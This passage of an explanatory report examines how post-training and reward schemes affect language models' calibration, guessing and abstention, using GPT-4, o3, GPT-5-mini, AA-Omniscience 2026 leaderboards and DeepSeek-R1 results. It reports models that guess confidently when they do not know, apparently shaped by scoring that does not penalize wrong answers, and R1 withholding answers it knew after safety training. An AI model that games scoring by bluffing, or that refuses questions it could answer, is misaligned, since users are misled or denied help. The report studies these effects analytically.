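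These findings concern how people respond to wording, while most of the training methods produce numbers. The difference may matter little for the models, since *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that models trained to express uncertainty in words did nearly as well as one trained to predict a number. Readers' responses are harder to predict, because the same hedge can suggest different probabilities to different people. In their main experiments, Damani, Bani-Harouni, Zhang, Liu and their co-authors compared confidence scores with correct answers or fact-checks, and did not test whether readers stop believing a date when they see "20%" beside it.

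## Evidence from released models

The experiments with rewards and stated confidence mostly used small open models and short training runs. Commercial assistants go through far more training, which combines many methods, and their developers publish little about it. Test results from these assistants can still show whether the same patterns appear in them.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

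An early clue came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU before and after post-training (all training that follows pretraining). It used the probability the model gave each answer letter as a measure of the model's confidence, and compared that with how often the letter was correct. The calibration gap between the two was 0.7 percentage points before and 7.4 after.

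This test couldn't have detected fabrication, so its result isn't evidence that post-training causes it. The model had to pick a letter every time, so it could neither invent a detail nor decline to answer. Post-training didn't reduce accuracy either. On the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI gave to both versions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

The theory of pretraining errors is another reason for caution, because a model must depart from the statistics of its training text to stop stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They mean a different kind of calibration from the one OpenAI plotted, which is a further reason not to infer a fabrication rate from the GPT-4 result.

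The plots do suggest that post-training damaged a signal that would help a model decide when to abstain, but the damage may be shallow. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied a model trained with RLHF that also seemed badly calibrated. Dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities fixed most of the problem. This flattens every distribution without changing which answer ranks first, so the training had mainly made the model too sure of the answers it already favoured.

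OpenAI also reported that base GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and that RLHF improved it a great deal. The same post-training reduced false answers on this test even though it worsened calibration on another.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their system card, the developer's report on their safety tests, included results on PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people. It compared the new models with o1, an earlier reasoning model.

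| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, the newer o3 gave more right answers than o1 but also twice as many wrong ones. If the figures for right and wrong answers are both shares of all questions, as they seem to be for SimpleQA, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of the questions, and o3 to only 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 would then have attempted 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

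OpenAI offered two explanations at the time. Smaller models such as o4-mini know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. And o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate ones and more inaccurate ones. OpenAI added that more research was needed to find the cause.

Neither explanation is complete. Limited knowledge explains why o4-mini got few questions right, but a model that knows less could also decline to answer more often. The remark about o3 describes its greater readiness to answer but doesn't explain it. A right-or-wrong reward is an obvious possible cause, since it almost eliminated abstention in the controlled runs by Wei and Gao and their colleagues. But OpenAI hasn't published the rewards it used, and o1, which abstained the most of the three, also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. So this kind of training doesn't always remove abstention, and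 something else about o3's training may have mattered more.

### Two small models with similar knowledge

OpenAI's later results showed the opposite trend. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported that the small reasoning version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions, while the older o4-mini declined 1%.

In the later rerun, Kalai and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess. The instruction added about six right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. GPT-5-mini therefore got only about 9% of the extra questions it answered right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer before. This assumes that the instruction didn't change its other answers much, but the difference is large. GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong, so it lost few right answers by refusing too often.

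When both models had to guess, they got about the same number of questions right, so most of the difference in false statements came from how readily they guessed. We would expect this if one had learned to abstain and the other hadn't. We can't tell from this comparison which part of the training was responsible, because these are different models rather than two copies of one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists reducing factual hallucinations as a focus of training, through better web browsing and greater reliability when a model answers from memory. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with browsing available, the share of factual claims containing errors was 26% lower for GPT-5's main model than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for its reasoning model than for o3. OpenAI didn't describe the training examples or rewards behind these gains. Some of the improvement may come from better searches,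 which would reduce errors without making the model more willing to admit ignorance.

### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

AA-Omniscience allows a comparison across companies. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. Artificial Analysis uses 3,000 questions in the new version, compared with 6,000 in the original. The test's "hallucination rate" is still the share of failures that were guesses.

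The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Figures marked "about" and the whole last column are calculated from the published figures. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

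| Model | Right | Share of failures that were guesses | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 67 | 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 65–79% | 59% | – | 12–21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | 4–5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2 |

The range for GPT-6.2 Astra follows from its rank, which was second in accuracy behind Fable 5.2. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

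Astra's 59% is a share of its failures, not of all its answers. Fable 5.2 guessed on a larger share of its failures than Opus 5.5 did, but it made fewer false statements because it failed much less often.

The rate can rise even when a model improves. Fable 5.2 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and had about nine other failures, mostly refusals or partial answers. If it learned the answers to five of those nine, its rate would rise from 57% to 75%, though it would give no more wrong answers. The rate is a good measure of what a model does when it lacks an answer, which is what the imitation and reward arguments are about. The last column is more useful for a user who wants to know how often to expect a falsehood.

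Which model is best depends on how heavily false answers are penalized. With one point off for each error, Fable 5.2 has a clear lead. With three points off, Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models would be nearly level, with scores between 42 and 46. With nine points off, Argon would score about 30 and Fable 5.2 about −29, so Fable 5.2 would do better by declining every question. This calculation assumes that the models' answers stay the same whatever the penalty, but a model told the penalty might decline more often.

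### Low rates with little knowledge

Some very small models also rarely guess. On the leaderboard for version 1.1, LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest, at 1%. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show how useful a model is.

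Recognizing ignorance may also be easier for a model with very little knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer, while one with some knowledge has to judge whether it has enough. This makes the Gemini 4 results more impressive than those of the tiny models, because Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and still declined most of the rest.

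Effort settings also complicate the comparison. Carbon guessed on 4% of its failures at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Its training was the same at both settings, so the difference must come from how the model was run. Perhaps longer reasoning turns up a plausible candidate that the model then gives as its answer, or perhaps it raises accuracy on hard questions but also adds some errors. Effort made little difference for Fable 5.2, which had 77% accuracy at high effort and 79% at maximum, with 12 or 13 wrong answers per 100 questions at both settings.

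The choice of questions also affects the measured rates. On the original test, Argon guessed on 15% of its failures and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on 51% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A month later, on version 1.1, the figures were 4% and 50%. Faulty questions in the original test could explain why only Argon's rate fell so much. A model that answers only when it is fairly sure makes few real errors, so answers wrongly marked as false make up a larger share of its recorded errors. Removing a different mix of questions could have had the same effect. Either way, we can't treat rates from the two versions as one series.

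Memorized questions are a less likely source of error. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on public and private questions, and an average difference of only 0.2 points.

### Large changes between generations

On the original version of the test, guessing rates fell a long way within about a year. Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was 38 points lower, which makes it about 50%. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15%. OpenAI's rate fell later than Google's, from 92% for the model before GPT-6 Astra to 51% for Astra,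 with a modest gain in accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

From Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Argon, accuracy fell from 55% to 50%, while wrong answers fell from about 22 per 100 questions to about 8. Argon therefore gave roughly three fewer wrong answers for every right answer it lost, a better ratio than most of the relabelling experiments achieved. Carbon then answered ten more questions per 100 correctly than Argon, with only two or three more wrong answers.

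These drops are too large and too quick to fit the view that frequent guessing is unavoidable in language models. Google didn't disclose Gemini 3 Pro's size, architecture or training methods, so outsiders can't tell whether its 88% came from unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data, from raters, from right-or-wrong rewards or from something else. The later drop could have come from credit for abstaining, better confidence training, or filters added outside the model.

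Changes in benchmarks may have played a part. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it made much the same case against penalty-free grading as Kalai and colleagues. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, now includes AA-Omniscience, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for not guessing. Model A from the earlier example, which guesses whenever it doesn't know, would earn 4.6 points from these two components, compared with 8.3 for the more cautious Model B, although A would score higher on accuracy alone.

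The timing fits the argument that benchmarks influence training, but no developer has shown that the ranking caused the change. The formula can also lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 replaced refusals on 1% of the questions with right answers, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.14, because guesses would make up a larger share of its remaining failures. The net score avoids this problem by penalizing each wrong answer.

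### Open base models and their assistants

AA-Omniscience compares finished assistants with one another. To find out what fine-tuning added, we also need the base model, which open releases often include. Results so far are mixed. Llama 2 Chat made far more false claims in biographies than its base model. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose base version isn't public, invented a sport for Michael Batkin only when it was continuing text.

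Anthropic's training against making things up may explain part of the difference, but the tests also differ. A biography can contain dozens of claims, and a base model imitating short examples will make fewer of them. When asked about one person's sport, a model can do little except answer or decline.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, reported that its reasoning model R1 correctly answered 63.7% of the questions in a Chinese version of SimpleQA, compared with 68.0% for the earlier V3. It attributed the decline to reinforcement learning for safety, which had made R1 refuse some questions, and stated that R1 would have scored above 70% without that stage. R1 still had the facts but had learned to withhold some answers for reasons largely unrelated to whether it knew them, so its refusals should not be counted as evidence of ignorance.
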